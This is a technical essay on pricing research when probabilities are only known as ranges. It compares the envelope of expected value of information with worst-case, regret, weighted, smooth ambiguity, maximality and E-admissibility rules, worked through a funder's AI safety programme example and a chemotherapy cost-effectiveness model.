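Here d is the largest distance between any two distributions in the set, where distance means the biggest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. L is the largest difference between any single option's highest and lowest shortfalls across the states. The funder has L = 10 and d = 0.4, so the envelope can be at most 4 wide, and its actual width is 3. If the range ran from 0.5 to 0.8, the limit and the actual width would both be 3, so no smaller value of L would work in every case. Iskandar's formula improves on a cruder one that uses four times the size of the largest payoff in place of L and would give the funder a limit of 16.

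The limit is useful because it depends only on the payoffs and the width of the range. A funder who could narrow the range to 0.55–0.65 would know that the value of perfect information varies by at most 1.

### Why partial information is harder

Most research addresses only some of what a decision-maker does not know. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) estimate the value of learning particular inputs to a model, to find out which uncertainties matter most to a decision. Learning one input exactly while the others remain uncertain is called partial perfect information.

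With full information, the best response to each state doesn't depend on the decision-maker's probabilities. Partial information leaves some uncertainty, so the best response to a result can depend on them. The expected shortfalls then no longer give the value of the information, and that value may be neither concave nor convex in the probabilities.

Iskandar's counterexample has two unknowns, z and s, each equal to 0 or 1. Research can reveal z but not s. One option is always worth 0, and the other has these values:

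| | s = 0 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 1 | −2 |
| z = 1 | 3 | −1 |

The two values of z are equally likely. The probability that s = 1 is t, which is the same for both values of z and could be anything from 0 to 1. The value of learning z is

½ max{0, 1 − 3t} + ½ max{0, 3 − 4t} − max{0, 2 − 3.5t}

The first two terms are the decision-maker's expected payoff from choosing after seeing z, and the last is their expected payoff from choosing without seeing it. If t = 0, the risky option is worth 1 or 3, depending on z, so they always take it. If t = 1, it is worth −2 or −1, so they always refuse it. Learning z is worth nothing in either case. But at t = 4/7 the risky option is worth −5/7 if z = 0 and 5/7 if z = 1, and it averages 0. Someone who learns z can take the option only when z = 1, so the information is worth half of 5/7, or 5/14. An analyst who checked only the two generators, t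 = 0 and t = 1, would wrongly report that the research has no value under any distribution in the set.

The lowest value of information can also occur inside the range of probabilities. De Lara and Gossner give a problem with two states and three main options. The first option is worth 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, the safe middle option is worth 2 in both, and the third is worth 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The safe option is best whenever the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If this is the range and a study identifies the true state 60% of the time, the study is worth about 0.13 at 1/3, where a result pointing to the first state makes the first option best. It is worth 0.08 at 4/5, where a result pointing to the second state makes the third option best. At 1/2, it is worth 0, because either result leaves the probability between 0.4 and 0.6, where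 the safe option is still best. Checking only the ends of the range would therefore miss the probabilities at which the study has no value.

Part of the shortcut still works if the same option is best under every distribution before the research, as the safe option is in this example. Iskandar shows that the highest value then occurs at a generator, though the lowest may still be anywhere.

In other cases the analyst has to search the set. *Full unified implementation algorithm and supplementary implementation material*, a supplement to a manuscript on imprecise probabilities in decision models, describes how. The analyst lists distributions that the evidence allows, simulates the decision many times under each, calculates the ordinary value of information for each distribution, and takes the lowest and highest values. If the list is only a sample from a larger set, the true envelope may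 be wider. Iskandar recommends checking more distributions near the apparent ends, especially when either end is close to the cost of the research.

### A worked example from medicine

Iskandar applies these methods to a health model that other researchers had already used to test value-of-information calculations. The model compares standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy with a more expensive drug that keeps some patients out of hospital. Patients in the model move between outpatient care, hospital, recovery and death. The model values each year of life in full health at £20,000 and subtracts the cost of treatment.

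The evidence leaves three inputs open. The drug's effect can be estimated from a trial alone, from pooled evidence, or from a conservative version that gives some of the evidence less weight. How often patients on standard care go into hospital and how often they die there can each be taken from either of two sources, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 generating distributions.

| Distribution | Better treatment | Value of perfect information per patient |
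|---|---|---|
| Reference | New drug | £329 |
| Lowest in the set | New drug | £84 |
| Highest of the 12 generators | Standard care, by a narrow margin | £349 |
| Highest in the set, including mixtures | Tie | £514 |

An analyst who used only the reference distribution would report a value of £329 and put the drug ahead by about £150 per patient. The full envelope runs from £84 to £514, a roughly sixfold difference. The upper end comes from a mixture that puts 37% of the weight on a distribution using the trial-only estimate and 63% on one using the conservative estimate. The trial-only estimate favours the drug and the conservative one favours standard care, so mixing them in these proportions produces a tie, where information is worth most. None of the 12 generators gives a value within £160 of £514.

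Iskandar also estimates the value of a new trial of the drug's effect. Under the reference distribution, a trial with 150 patients in each group is worth about £243 per patient and one with 2,000 in each group about £320. The larger trial is worth between £78 and £339 across the 12 generators, and its value under a mixture could fall outside that range.

These figures can't be used to estimate how wide an envelope would be for research on AI, because the chemotherapy model's inputs are based on trial results and hospital records, and its list of possible outcomes is short and uncontroversial. But the example shows that a reference distribution can give a precise-looking answer even when the choice of treatment and most of the value of further research depend on which evidence the analyst trusts.

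### Comparing the envelope with the cost

A funder can compare the cost of research with both ends of the envelope. If the cost is below the lower end, the research is worthwhile under every distribution in the credal set. If it is above the upper end, the research is worthwhile under none of them. Anywhere in between, it is worthwhile under some distributions and not under others. For perfect information about the programme, with an envelope from 2 to 5, the results are:

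| Cost | Probabilities at which it is worth buying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All from 0.4 to 0.8 | Worthwhile under every distribution |
| 3 | From 0.4 up to, but not including, 0.7 | Worthwhile under some |
| 6 | None | Worthwhile under none |

The *Plain-language glossary for practitioners*, written for the same manuscript as the algorithm, subtracts a study's cost from its value before making the comparison. It calls a study "robustly worthwhile" if the lowest net value is above zero, and "assumption-dependent" if the range of net values includes zero. The 80% study cannot be robustly worthwhile at any positive price, because it has no value to a funder at 0.8. The 90% study is robustly worthwhile if it costs less than 1. No study can be worth more than perfect information, so the funder can reject any study of the question that costs more than 5.

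The comparison is only reliable if the ends of the envelope are correct. Suppose perfect information costs 4.5. It is worth 4 at a probability of 0.4 and 2 at 0.8, so a funder who checked only those two probabilities would conclude that the research is never worth buying, even though it is worth buying at any probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The same mistake would occur in the chemotherapy model at a cost of £400 per patient, which is more than perfect information is worth under any of the 12 generators but less than it is worth under some mixtures.

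Iskandar tries three thresholds in that model. Perfect information is worthwhile under every distribution at £50 per patient and under none at £800. At £250 the answer depends on the distribution, but an analyst using only the reference figure of £329 would approve the research without seeing that some distributions give a different answer.

Each value in the envelope is a gain over the funder's best choice without the information under that distribution. That choice changes from not funding to funding as p passes 0.5. The change doesn't matter at a cost of 1, because buying perfect information and acting on it is worth 10p − 1, which is more than either funding or not funding is worth at every p in the range. At a cost of 5.5, buying is never the best choice, but not funding is best at p = 0.4 and funding is best at p = 0.8, so the funder can rule out buying the information without knowing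 whether to fund.

In the middle case, the envelope shows which values of p favor buying. At a cost of 3, the funder should buy if p is below 0.7 and should not if it is above, so an argument that ruled out everything above 0.7 would justify buying. Without such an argument, the envelope doesn't determine whether to buy. A credal set doesn't imply that equal stretches of its range are equally likely, so the funder can't justify buying on the grounds that the range from 0.4 to 0.7 makes up three quarters of the set.

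To decide whether to buy the information at a cost of 3, the funder needs a rule for choosing when probabilities are ranges. According to the supplement with the algorithm, analysts should choose and justify that rule before they see the results, and report the value it gives separately from the envelope. That value can differ widely from the envelope, and under the worst-case rule it can exceed the envelope's upper end.

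## The value of information under worst-case, regret and weighted rules

At a price of 3, perfect information is worth buying under some of the funder's probabilities and not under others. A rule that gives every option a single score settles the matter, because it also puts a price on information. If C is the score, and a plan δ assigns a choice to every possible result, then

value of information = max_δ C(δ) − maxₐ C(a)

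The informed plan is to fund the programme only if it will help. It is worth 10p, which ranges from 4 to 8. Funding straight away is worth between −2 and 6, and not funding is worth 0. Each rule converts these ranges to scores differently.

### The worst-case rule

The worst-case score of an option is its lowest expected value across the credal set 𝒫:

C(a) = min over P in 𝒫 of Σₛ P(s) V(a, s)

Under the worst-case rule, funding scores −2, not funding scores 0 and the informed plan scores 4. Without information, the funder would not fund the programme, so perfect information is worth 4 − 0 = 4. Acting on the study that is right 80% of the time has an expected value of 10p − 2, which is 2 at its lowest, so the study is worth 2 − 0 = 2. Paying c for information lowers the plan's score by c, so these values are also the most the funder should pay.

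In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler identified the preferences that lead to this rule. The two most important conditions are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportions, never changes which one a person prefers. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a person who knows nothing about a coin's bias may prefer an even mixture of a bet on heads and a bet on tails to either bet alone, because the mixture's value doesn't depend on the bias. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person meets these two conditions and some standard ones exactly when they rank options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

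The set in their theorem comes from a person's preferences, not directly from the evidence, so it can mix what the person believes with how cautious they are. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) separate the two in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. If two funders have the same evidence, the more cautious one might behave as if its range were wider. A funder can avoid this confusion by including only the distributions its evidence allows, but Klibanoff and colleagues point out that it then has to take the most cautious possible attitude towards them.

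A more practical objection is that the price depends on extreme distributions. The funder's 4 is ten times the lower end of its range. If one more adviser persuaded the funder to reduce the lower end to 0.3, the price would fall to 3, while raising the upper end from 0.8 to 0.95 would leave the price unchanged. Iskandar accepts that the rule can be too conservative when the credal set is broad, and recommends it for people who need a guarantee, such as a regulator whose conclusion must hold under every distribution the evidence allows. In his chemotherapy model, the worst-case value of perfect information is about £189 per patient. A worst-case decision-maker would therefore refuse to pay £250, although the reference distribution gives a value of £329.

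The rule can also select an option that is not best under any distribution in the set. Troffaes compares following the rule to playing against nature, which picks the distribution that hurts the player most. In his coin example, where the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, the rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. For every chance of heads in that range, some other bet has a higher expected value. But no other bet has an expected value of at least 2.35 across the whole range, so the choice makes sense for someone who wants that guarantee.

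### Minimax regret and its benchmark

A worst-case funder pays close attention to distributions under which every choice turns out badly, even though it can do nothing about them. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, counts only the losses that a different choice would have avoided. In Halpern and Leung (2015), *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, the regret of option a in state s is the same shortfall that gives the value of perfect information:

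R(a, s) = max_b V(b, s) − V(a, s)

where b ranges over a menu of options. With a credal set, what counts is an option's highest expected regret across the set. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain why this differs from the worst-case rule only when there are several distributions. Under a single distribution, the expected value of the benchmark is a constant, so minimising regret is the same as maximising expected value. Across a set, the benchmark changes with the distribution.

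Iskandar describes a different benchmark, the option with the highest expected value under each distribution. For a funder without information, this is the higher of 20p − 10 and 0. Halpern and Leung's benchmark is the best option in each state, which has an expected value of 10p. The choice matters a great deal when one of the plans uses information, and the funder has at least three possible benchmarks:

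| Benchmark under each distribution | Largest regret without information | Largest regret with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice in each situation's own menu | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Best uninformed choice throughout | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Fully informed choice throughout | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In every row, a funder without information does best to fund the programme, whereas a worst-case funder does best not to. With the first two benchmarks, the largest regret is 2 for funding, at p = 0.4, and 6 for not funding, at p = 0.8. With the third, it is 6 for funding and 8 for not funding. The −2 in the second row means that the informed plan beats the best uninformed choice by at least 2 under every distribution.

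The first benchmark is seriously flawed as a way to price research. Under it, the 80% study is also worth 2, because following the study is the best of the plans available with it at every p in the range, and so has no regret. Following a perfect study has no regret either, so the funder would pay nothing extra to replace the 80% study with a perfect one, although the perfect study is worth 2 more under every distribution.

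The worst-case rule does not have this problem in the funder's case, where a study that is right a fraction r of the time is worth 10r − 6 once r exceeds 0.6. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves more generally that, for worst-case decision-makers whose credal sets have a particular structure, a more informative study is always at least as valuable as a less informative one, whether or not they can choose at random. One study is more informative than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if adding noise to its results would reproduce the other study. This definition leaves many pairs of studies unranked. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) ranks some of these pairs by their value to a worst-case decision-maker whose set of beliefs comes entirely from the study's output.

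A funder can choose between the other two benchmarks by treating the purchase as a third option, so that it can fund now, decline now, or pay c and act on what it learns. Suppose it compares each option with the best of the three under each distribution. At a price of 4, buying has a maximum regret of 2, because at p = 0.8 funding outright is worth 6 and buying is worth 8 − 4. Funding outright also has a maximum regret of 2, at p = 0.4. The highest price worth paying is therefore 4, the same as with the uninformed benchmark. If the funder instead uses Halpern and Leung's benchmark, the best option in each state, buying always has a regret of c and funding has a maximum regret of 6, so the highest price is 6. The figure of 2 in the first row matches neither price because it comes from subtracting regrets that have different benchmarks.

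Halpern and Leung discuss the related problem of whether options a person has already given up should stay in the benchmark. Earlier work usually left them out. In their example, a student with an exam in two days plans to study tomorrow, then tomorrow puts it off again. This happens if the benchmark leaves out the options already passed up, but not if it includes them. Halpern and Leung prove that including them prevents such reversals when the person learns nothing new along the way. When the person does learn something, including them is still necessary but not sufficient. This is some reason for a funder to use the same benchmark before and after deciding whether to buy information.

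The most familiar objection to regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the funder could also support a rival programme, with payoffs of +10 if the first programme would backfire and −10 if it would help. Measured against the best option in each state, the largest regrets are 12 for the original programme, 10 for funding neither and 16 for the rival. The funder switches from the original programme to funding neither, even though the rival ranks last of the three. A defender of regret can answer that the rival changes what the funder stands to miss. That is reasonable for someone who must justify a decision against the alternatives, but it makes the value of research depend on how thoroughly someone has listed the options.

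Regret also depends on extreme distributions, since a single distribution determines each option's score. Halpern and Leung partly address this by giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 for its reliability and multiplying its expected regret by that weight. If the funder's set contained only 0.4 and 0.8, with weights of 0.5 and 1 respectively, the largest weighted regret from funding would fall from 6 to 3, and so would the value of perfect information. But the funder would have to justify the weights.

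### Weighting the worst and best cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. With weight α on the worst case, the score is

C(a) = α × (lowest expected value of a) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value of a)

The funder's score is −2α + 6(1 − α) = 6 − 8α for funding, 0 for not funding and 4α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 4α for the informed plan. Without information, the funder would fund if α is below 0.75. Perfect information is therefore worth 2 + 4α up to α = 0.75 and 8 − 4α above that.

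| Weight on the worst case (α) | Score for funding | Score for the informed plan | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

The value of information rises with pessimism up to 0.75, because more pessimism lowers the score for funding twice as fast as the score for the informed plan. Beyond 0.75 the value falls, because the funder would decline without the information, and more pessimism then lowers only the score for the informed plan.

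All the values in the last column also appear in the envelope because funding and the informed plan both do better as p rises. Weighting their lowest and highest values therefore gives the same scores as using a single probability of 0.8 − 0.4α. A weight of α = 0.5 is equivalent to a probability of 0.6, the midpoint of the range, so a funder who could not justify choosing that probability will find the weight no easier to justify.

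Defenders can reply that α describes an attitude, not a belief, and that using α gives different results from using a single probability when some options do better as p falls. With α = 0.9, funding the original programme scores −1.2 and funding its rival scores −5.2. No single probability gives both programmes a negative value, because the more likely one is to help, the more likely the other is to backfire. A funder could also choose α once and use it for every decision, but would need a new probability for each programme.

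The weight is still unexplained. Iskandar requires the analyst to justify it from the context of the decision. Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves*, treat the rule as a way to combine two selves within one person. If one is a pessimist and the other an optimist, α is the pessimist's share of the influence. This may be a fair description of a foundation with a cautious board and an ambitious director, but somebody must still decide how much influence each should have. For the funder, that choice changes the price of perfect information from 2 to 5.

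### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The worst-case, regret and weighted rules depend on the ends of the range. Klibanoff and colleagues instead use every distribution the decision-maker considers relevant, and give each a weight μ(P) for how likely it is to be the right one. The score is

C(a) = Σ over P of μ(P) φ(EV_P(a))

where EV_P(a) is the expected value of a under P and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the decision-maker just averages the distributions and maximises expected value. If φ is concave, so that each further gain counts for less, the decision-maker dislikes options whose expected value varies from one distribution to another. In this model μ represents beliefs and φ represents the attitude to ambiguity.

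The two levels are treated differently because some probabilities have better support than others. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. That person knows much less than someone holding a lottery ticket with an objective 20% chance of winning, and so may want to act more cautiously.

Suppose the funder puts equal weight on 0.4 and 0.8 and uses φ(v) = −exp(−v/4). With an exponential φ, adding the same amount to an option's value under every distribution does not change the funder's caution. Converting an option's score back into the funder's units gives the guaranteed amount that the funder considers equally good. For an option worth v₁ at 0.4 and v₂ at 0.8, that amount is −4 ln(½exp(−v₁/4) + ½exp(−v₂/4)).

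| | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.8 | Average | Equivalent guaranteed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | −2 | 6 | 2 | 0.265 |
| Do not fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on perfect information | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.520 |

Perfect information is worth about 5.25 to the ambiguity-averse funder, compared with 4 for a funder with the same weights and no ambiguity aversion. It is worth more because it makes the result less sensitive to which probability is right. The value of funding differs by 8 between the two distributions, and ambiguity aversion lowers its average by 1.735. The value of the informed plan differs by only 4, and ambiguity aversion lowers its average by 0.48.

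More ambiguity aversion can also lower the value of perfect information. Replacing the 4 in φ with a smaller number makes the funder more averse. The value rises to about 5.42 when that number is about 3.28, where the funder is indifferent between funding and not funding. As that number shrinks further, the value falls towards 4, the value under the worst-case rule. Klibanoff and colleagues describe this rule as the extreme case of their model, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

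For a funder with only a range, the main difficulty is specifying μ, because a credal set contains no weights. The smooth rule is most useful to someone who has weights but does not trust them enough to treat the average, 0.6, as a well-supported probability.

Economists have also argued about the model's foundations. Its original justification uses preferences over bets on which probability is right. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, describes thought experiments, similar to Ellsberg's, that he thinks undermine this justification and the claim that the model separates beliefs from attitudes. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that their model handles his examples naturally, and that some of them show its advantages over the worst-case rule.

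Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth rule from preferences over ordinary options instead. They study a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the right distribution. This fits repeated events better than the funder's problem, because if the programme runs only once, its success or failure will not reveal whether its chance of helping was 0.4 or 0.8.

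### What a wider range does

Now suppose the funder knows nothing about the programme, and its probability range runs from 0 to 1. The rules no longer give even roughly similar prices for perfect information.

| Rule | Range 0.4 to 0.8 | Range 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4 | 0 |
| Regret, each situation's own menu | 2 | 10 |
| Regret, best uninformed choice | 4 | 10 |
| Regret, fully informed choice | 6 | 10 |
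| Weighted, α = 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Smooth, equal weight on the two ends | 5.25 | 2.46 |
| Envelope | 2 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

For any range that includes 0.5, the worst-case value is ten times the lower end, because the informed plan does worst when the programme is least likely to help. If that lowest probability is 0, perfect information can only confirm that the programme will backfire. The funder would not have funded it anyway, so the information is worth nothing. Regret against the fully informed choice is the smaller of 10(1 − l) and 10u, where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range. As the range widens, the potential regret from both of the funder's uninformed choices grows, and information removes all of it.

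Both extremes are hard to accept. The worst-case funder would pay nothing for research because there is nothing left to learn under one possible distribution, even though its actual problem is that it knows nothing. The regret funder would pay 9.9 for perfect information because not funding has a possible regret of 10. It would then end up with 0.1 if the programme helps and −9.9 if it backfires, when it could have had 0 for certain by not funding.

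The value of information falls to 0 under the worst-case rule because the funder can safely decline both the programme and its rival. A worst-case decision-maker therefore pays least for research when the range is wide and doing nothing is safe. If the funder had to choose one of the two, a wider range would make information more valuable, because the worst-case value of each choice would fall while the informed plan would still be worth 10 under every distribution. The worst-case value of perfect information would be 12 with a range from 0.4 to 0.6, and 20 with a range from 0 to 1.

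Snow (2010), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, studied a version of the smooth model. According to Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities*, Snow proved that information that resolves ambiguity is worth more when there is more ambiguity and when the decision-maker is more averse to it. This does not conflict with the fall in the smooth funder's price from 5.25 to 2.46 as the range widened, because that price was for perfect information, which reveals whether the programme will help and not just which probability is right.

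For the smooth funder, learning whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.8 is worth about 1.70. If the two possibilities are 0 and 1, learning which is right is worth about 2.46, the same as perfect information, because the probability then determines the outcome. The value of resolving ambiguity rises as the range widens, in line with Snow's result. A worst-case funder would pay nothing to learn the probability in either case, because it would decline without the information and might still decline after learning the probability.

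The effect of greater ambiguity aversion depends on how the funder scores its plan before it learns the probability. Without it, learning whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.8 is worth 1. If the funder applies φ to the plan, the value rises to about 1.79 as aversion grows and then falls towards 0, because the funder also dislikes not knowing which answer it will get. If it takes a plain average of the two answers, because the ambiguity will be gone before it has to choose, the value never falls and approaches 3.

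In *Value and demand for genetic information and ambiguity aversion revisited*, Felder and Sevim (2024) found a similar contrast for genetic tests. In the smooth model, ambiguity aversion raises the value of a test for people who think they are unlikely to carry a mutation. In an extended model, where the aversion arises only from uncertainty about what the test will show, ambiguity aversion lowers the test's value and can lead people to avoid testing. Felder and Sevim suggest this might explain why few people take such tests. Snow's result therefore does not guarantee that ambiguity-averse people will want more research.

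Attanasi and Montesano show that an ambiguity-averse person may pay for information that cannot change what they do. In their example, someone must bet on a ball from an urn of green and blue balls in unknown proportions, and can pay to learn the proportions first. Someone maximizing expected value would pay nothing for the information, because they have to bet either way. In their model, someone who is as ambiguity-averse as possible but indifferent to risk would pay up to half the difference between the two prizes. If the person could decline the bet after learning the proportions, the information would also help them decide whether to bet. The formula at the start of this section excludes any payment for relief from ambiguity alone, because a plan that ignores the information has the same score as the same choice made without it.

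### Values above the envelope

The smooth rule's 5.25 and the informed-benchmark regret of 6 are both higher than 5, the most that perfect information is worth under any single distribution. Iskandar gives a simple case in which the value under the worst-case rule also exceeds the envelope. There is no safe choice, only strategy A, which is worth 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and strategy B, which is worth −1 in the first and 1 in the second. The credal set contains every distribution.

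If x is the probability of the first state, perfect information is worth 1 − |2x − 1|. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and peaks at 1 when x = ½. But under the worst-case rule, perfect information is worth 1 − (−1) = 2, because each strategy scores −1 at worst and the informed plan always scores 1.

The excess arises because the rule scores different options under different distributions. Strategy A is worth −1 only when the second state is certain, and strategy B only when the first state is certain. Under any one distribution, at least one of them is worth 0 or more. The worst-case decision-maker behaves as if the distribution depended on their choice and were always the worst one for the strategy they chose.

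A coin flip between the two strategies removes the excess. It is worth 0 under every distribution, so the best worst-case score without information rises from −1 to 0 and the value of perfect information falls to 1, the top of the envelope. This is the kind of mixture that Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion condition favours. Iskandar shows that randomising always keeps the worst-case value within the envelope. Let f(P) be the value of choosing with perfect information under P, and g(P) the value of the best uninformed choice. If every mixture of options is available, a standard theorem from game theory makes the best worst-case score without information equal to the lowest value of g. If g is lowest at P*, then

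min f − g(P*) ≤ f(P*) − g(P*) ≤ highest EVPI

The worst-case value also never falls below the lower end of the envelope, with or without a coin.

When regret is measured against the fully informed choice and the funder can't randomize, the value of perfect information is always at least the envelope's upper end. Under the distribution where perfect information is worth most, every option falls short of the informed choice by at least that amount, so every option's largest regret is at least as high. If the funder can flip a fair coin to decide whether to fund, its expected shortfall is 5 at every p, and the value falls from 6 to 5. With the range from 0 to 1, the coin lowers the value from 10 to 5, so the funder who would have paid 9.9 for the information will now pay at most 5.

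In the original worst-case calculation, allowing the funder to decide by coin toss leaves the price at 4, because not funding already has the best score and any chance of funding lowers it.

Iskandar leaves out coin flips unless the analyst lists them as options, because health services cannot usually choose treatments at random. A coin flip also stops protecting the decision-maker once it lands on strategy A, which still has a worst-case score of −1. If a funder can pay for half of the programme, and half of the programme has half the effect, good or bad, it can get the coin's average payoffs without a coin flip. When this is possible, a price above the envelope is mostly a result of leaving the partial grant off the list of options. The smooth rule's 5.25 exceeds the envelope for a different reason, which is that the funder dislikes an uncertain expected value and perfect information reduces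 that uncertainty.

### Keeping to the plan

All of these values assume that the funder will carry out the plan it scored in advance. Lim and Park point out that people often do not. A regulator may publish a rule for approving drugs and then, after seeing the trial data, reject a drug that satisfies it. Someone with a single probability distribution who updates it in the standard way has no reason to abandon the plan, because the best plan in advance is also best after each result. With several distributions, the action that is best in advance under the worst-case or regret rule can differ from the one that is best once the data are in.

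This cannot happen with perfect information, since no uncertainty remains, and it does not happen with the 80% study either. After a favourable result, the probability that the programme helps lies between about 0.73 and 0.94, and a worst-case funder would fund it. After an unfavourable result, the probability lies between about 0.14 and 0.5, and the same funder would decline. Both choices match the plan, so a price of 2 is sound even for a funder who decides afresh after the study. When the plan and the later choice conflict, the price is reliable only for someone who can commit to the plan, and a worst-case decision-maker who cannot commit may do better to refuse free evidence.

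Lim and Park propose rules that avoid the conflict. The decision-maker works out what they would do after each possible result, using a worst-case rule if they wish, and then averages over the results. This requires a single probability for each result, though not for each state of the world. Lim and Park think a researcher may well have these probabilities. For example, a development economist may know from past studies what kinds of findings to expect from a trial of cash transfers. The funder would need a comparable record of studies of AI safety programmes, because its own range for the chance of a favourable result runs from 0.44 to 0.68.

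## Rules that leave several options permissible: maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality and E-admissibility do not assign scores to options, so they cannot be used to calculate the value of information by subtracting one score from another, as the worst-case, regret, weighted and smooth rules can. They can only require research at a given cost, permit it alongside other options or rule it out.

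### The two definitions

The statistician Peter Walley and the economist Amartya Sen are the usual sources for maximality, and the philosopher Isaac Levi for E-admissibility. Troffaes also traces E-admissibility to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem on free evidence. For a credal set 𝒫:

- Option a is maximal if, for every rival b, there is some P in 𝒫 with EV_P(a) ≥ EV_P(b).
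- Option a is E-admissible if there is some P in 𝒫 with EV_P(a) ≥ EV_P(b) for every rival b.

The definitions differ only in the order of "for every rival" and "there is some P". *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* explains that the distribution supporting a maximal option may change from one rival to the next, whereas an E-admissible option needs one distribution that supports it against all of them. With only two options, the rules always agree.

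In Troffaes's coin example, maximality permits four of the six bets and E-admissibility permits three. The bet that only maximality permits is the worst-case rule's choice, which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. It is maximal because no other single bet has a higher expected payoff across the whole range of probabilities. Troffaes points out that choosing at random between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, gives a higher expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

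### Thresholds for perfect information

Suppose perfect information costs c. The funder can fund the programme now, not fund it, or buy the information and act on it. Buying and then acting can count as a single plan here, because once the funder knows whether the programme will help, only one choice is sensible under any rule. The plan is worth 10p − c, which compares with the other two options as follows:

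| Comparison | Difference in expected value | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research minus funding now | 10(1 − p) − c | 6 − c | 2 − c |
| Research minus not funding | 10p − c | 4 − c | 8 − c |

If c is below 2, all four figures on the right are positive, so research beats both alternatives under every distribution and both rules require research. When c reaches 2, funding now matches research at p = 0.8 and becomes permissible. When c reaches 4, not funding matches research at p = 0.4 and becomes permissible too.

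Research stops being E-admissible when no distribution makes it the best of the three options. Its advantage over the better of the other two is largest at p = 0.5, where research is worth 5 − c and the others are worth 0, so the limit on c is 5. Research stops being maximal only when a single alternative beats it under every distribution. Funding now does so once c is above 6, and not funding does so only above 8, so the limit is 6.

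| Cost of perfect information | Permissible under maximality | Permissible under E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Research | Research |
| From 2, but below 4 | Research, funding now | Research, funding now |
| From 4 to 5 | All three | All three |
| Above 5, up to 6 | All three | Funding now, not funding |
| Above 6 | Funding now, not funding | Funding now, not funding |

Neither rule ranks funding above not funding. But if research costs less than 4, both rules exclude not funding, because research is better than not funding under every distribution.

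The scoring rules' prices for this range all lie between 2 and 6. Iskandar leaves the convention open, so a funder could report either the highest cost at which research is required (2) or the highest at which it is permissible (5 or 6). The funder is not indifferent at either figure, or at any other price.

### Why the rules disagree between 5 and 6

At a cost of 5.5, research is better than funding now if p is below 0.45 and better than not funding if p is above 0.55. No value of p meets both conditions, so research is not the best option under any distribution in the funder's credal set. Whether funding now or not funding is best depends on the distribution.

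Both limits come from the shortfalls D(a, s) of the uninformed options:

- E-admissibility permits research if c ≤ max_P minₐ Σₛ P(s) D(a, s).
- Maximality permits research if c ≤ minₐ max_P Σₛ P(s) D(a, s).

The first limit is the upper end of the envelope. The second is the price under minimax regret with the fully informed benchmark, which is never lower than the first. Both rules require research when its cost is below the lower end of the envelope.

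If the funder can also toss a fair coin to decide whether to fund, the toss is worth 10p − 5, half the value of funding. Research at a cost of 5.5 is worth 10p − 5.5, which is 0.5 less under every distribution, so it is no longer maximal. Nor is research maximal at any other cost above 5, so the two rules now agree. Troffaes notes that they always agree when the decision-maker can choose any mixture of the options.

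Without the coin toss, a defender of maximality can ask which alternative a funder who buys research at 5.5 should have taken, since neither funding nor not funding is clearly better. A defender of E-admissibility cannot answer by comparing the options in pairs, because the rule can reject an option that would be permissible against each rival separately. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, counts this against the rule. But a funder who can toss a coin or give half a grant, as funders usually can, has a clearly better alternative, so 5 is the right limit for that funder under either rule.

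### Imperfect studies and wider ranges

A study that is right 80% of the time is worth 2 less than perfect information throughout the funder's range. Its advantage over funding now is therefore 8 − 10p − c, which is −c at p = 0.8. Funding now is then better than the study at any positive cost, so neither rule ever requires the study.

| Research | Required if the cost is below | E-admissible up to | Maximal up to |
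|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Study that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Study that is right 80% of the time | No positive cost | 3 | 4 |

These limits assume that the funder follows the study's result. After an unfavourable result from the 80% study, funding and not funding are tied under the distribution with p = 0.8, so both rules would still permit the funder to ignore the result. An unfavourable result from the 90% study leaves every probability in the range below 0.5, so neither rule would permit the funder to ignore it.

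Widening the range makes both rules less likely to require research. For a range from l to u, they require perfect information only if it costs less than both 10l and 10(1 − u).

| Range for p | Required if the cost is below | E-admissible up to | Maximal up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 to 1 | No positive cost | 5 | 10 |

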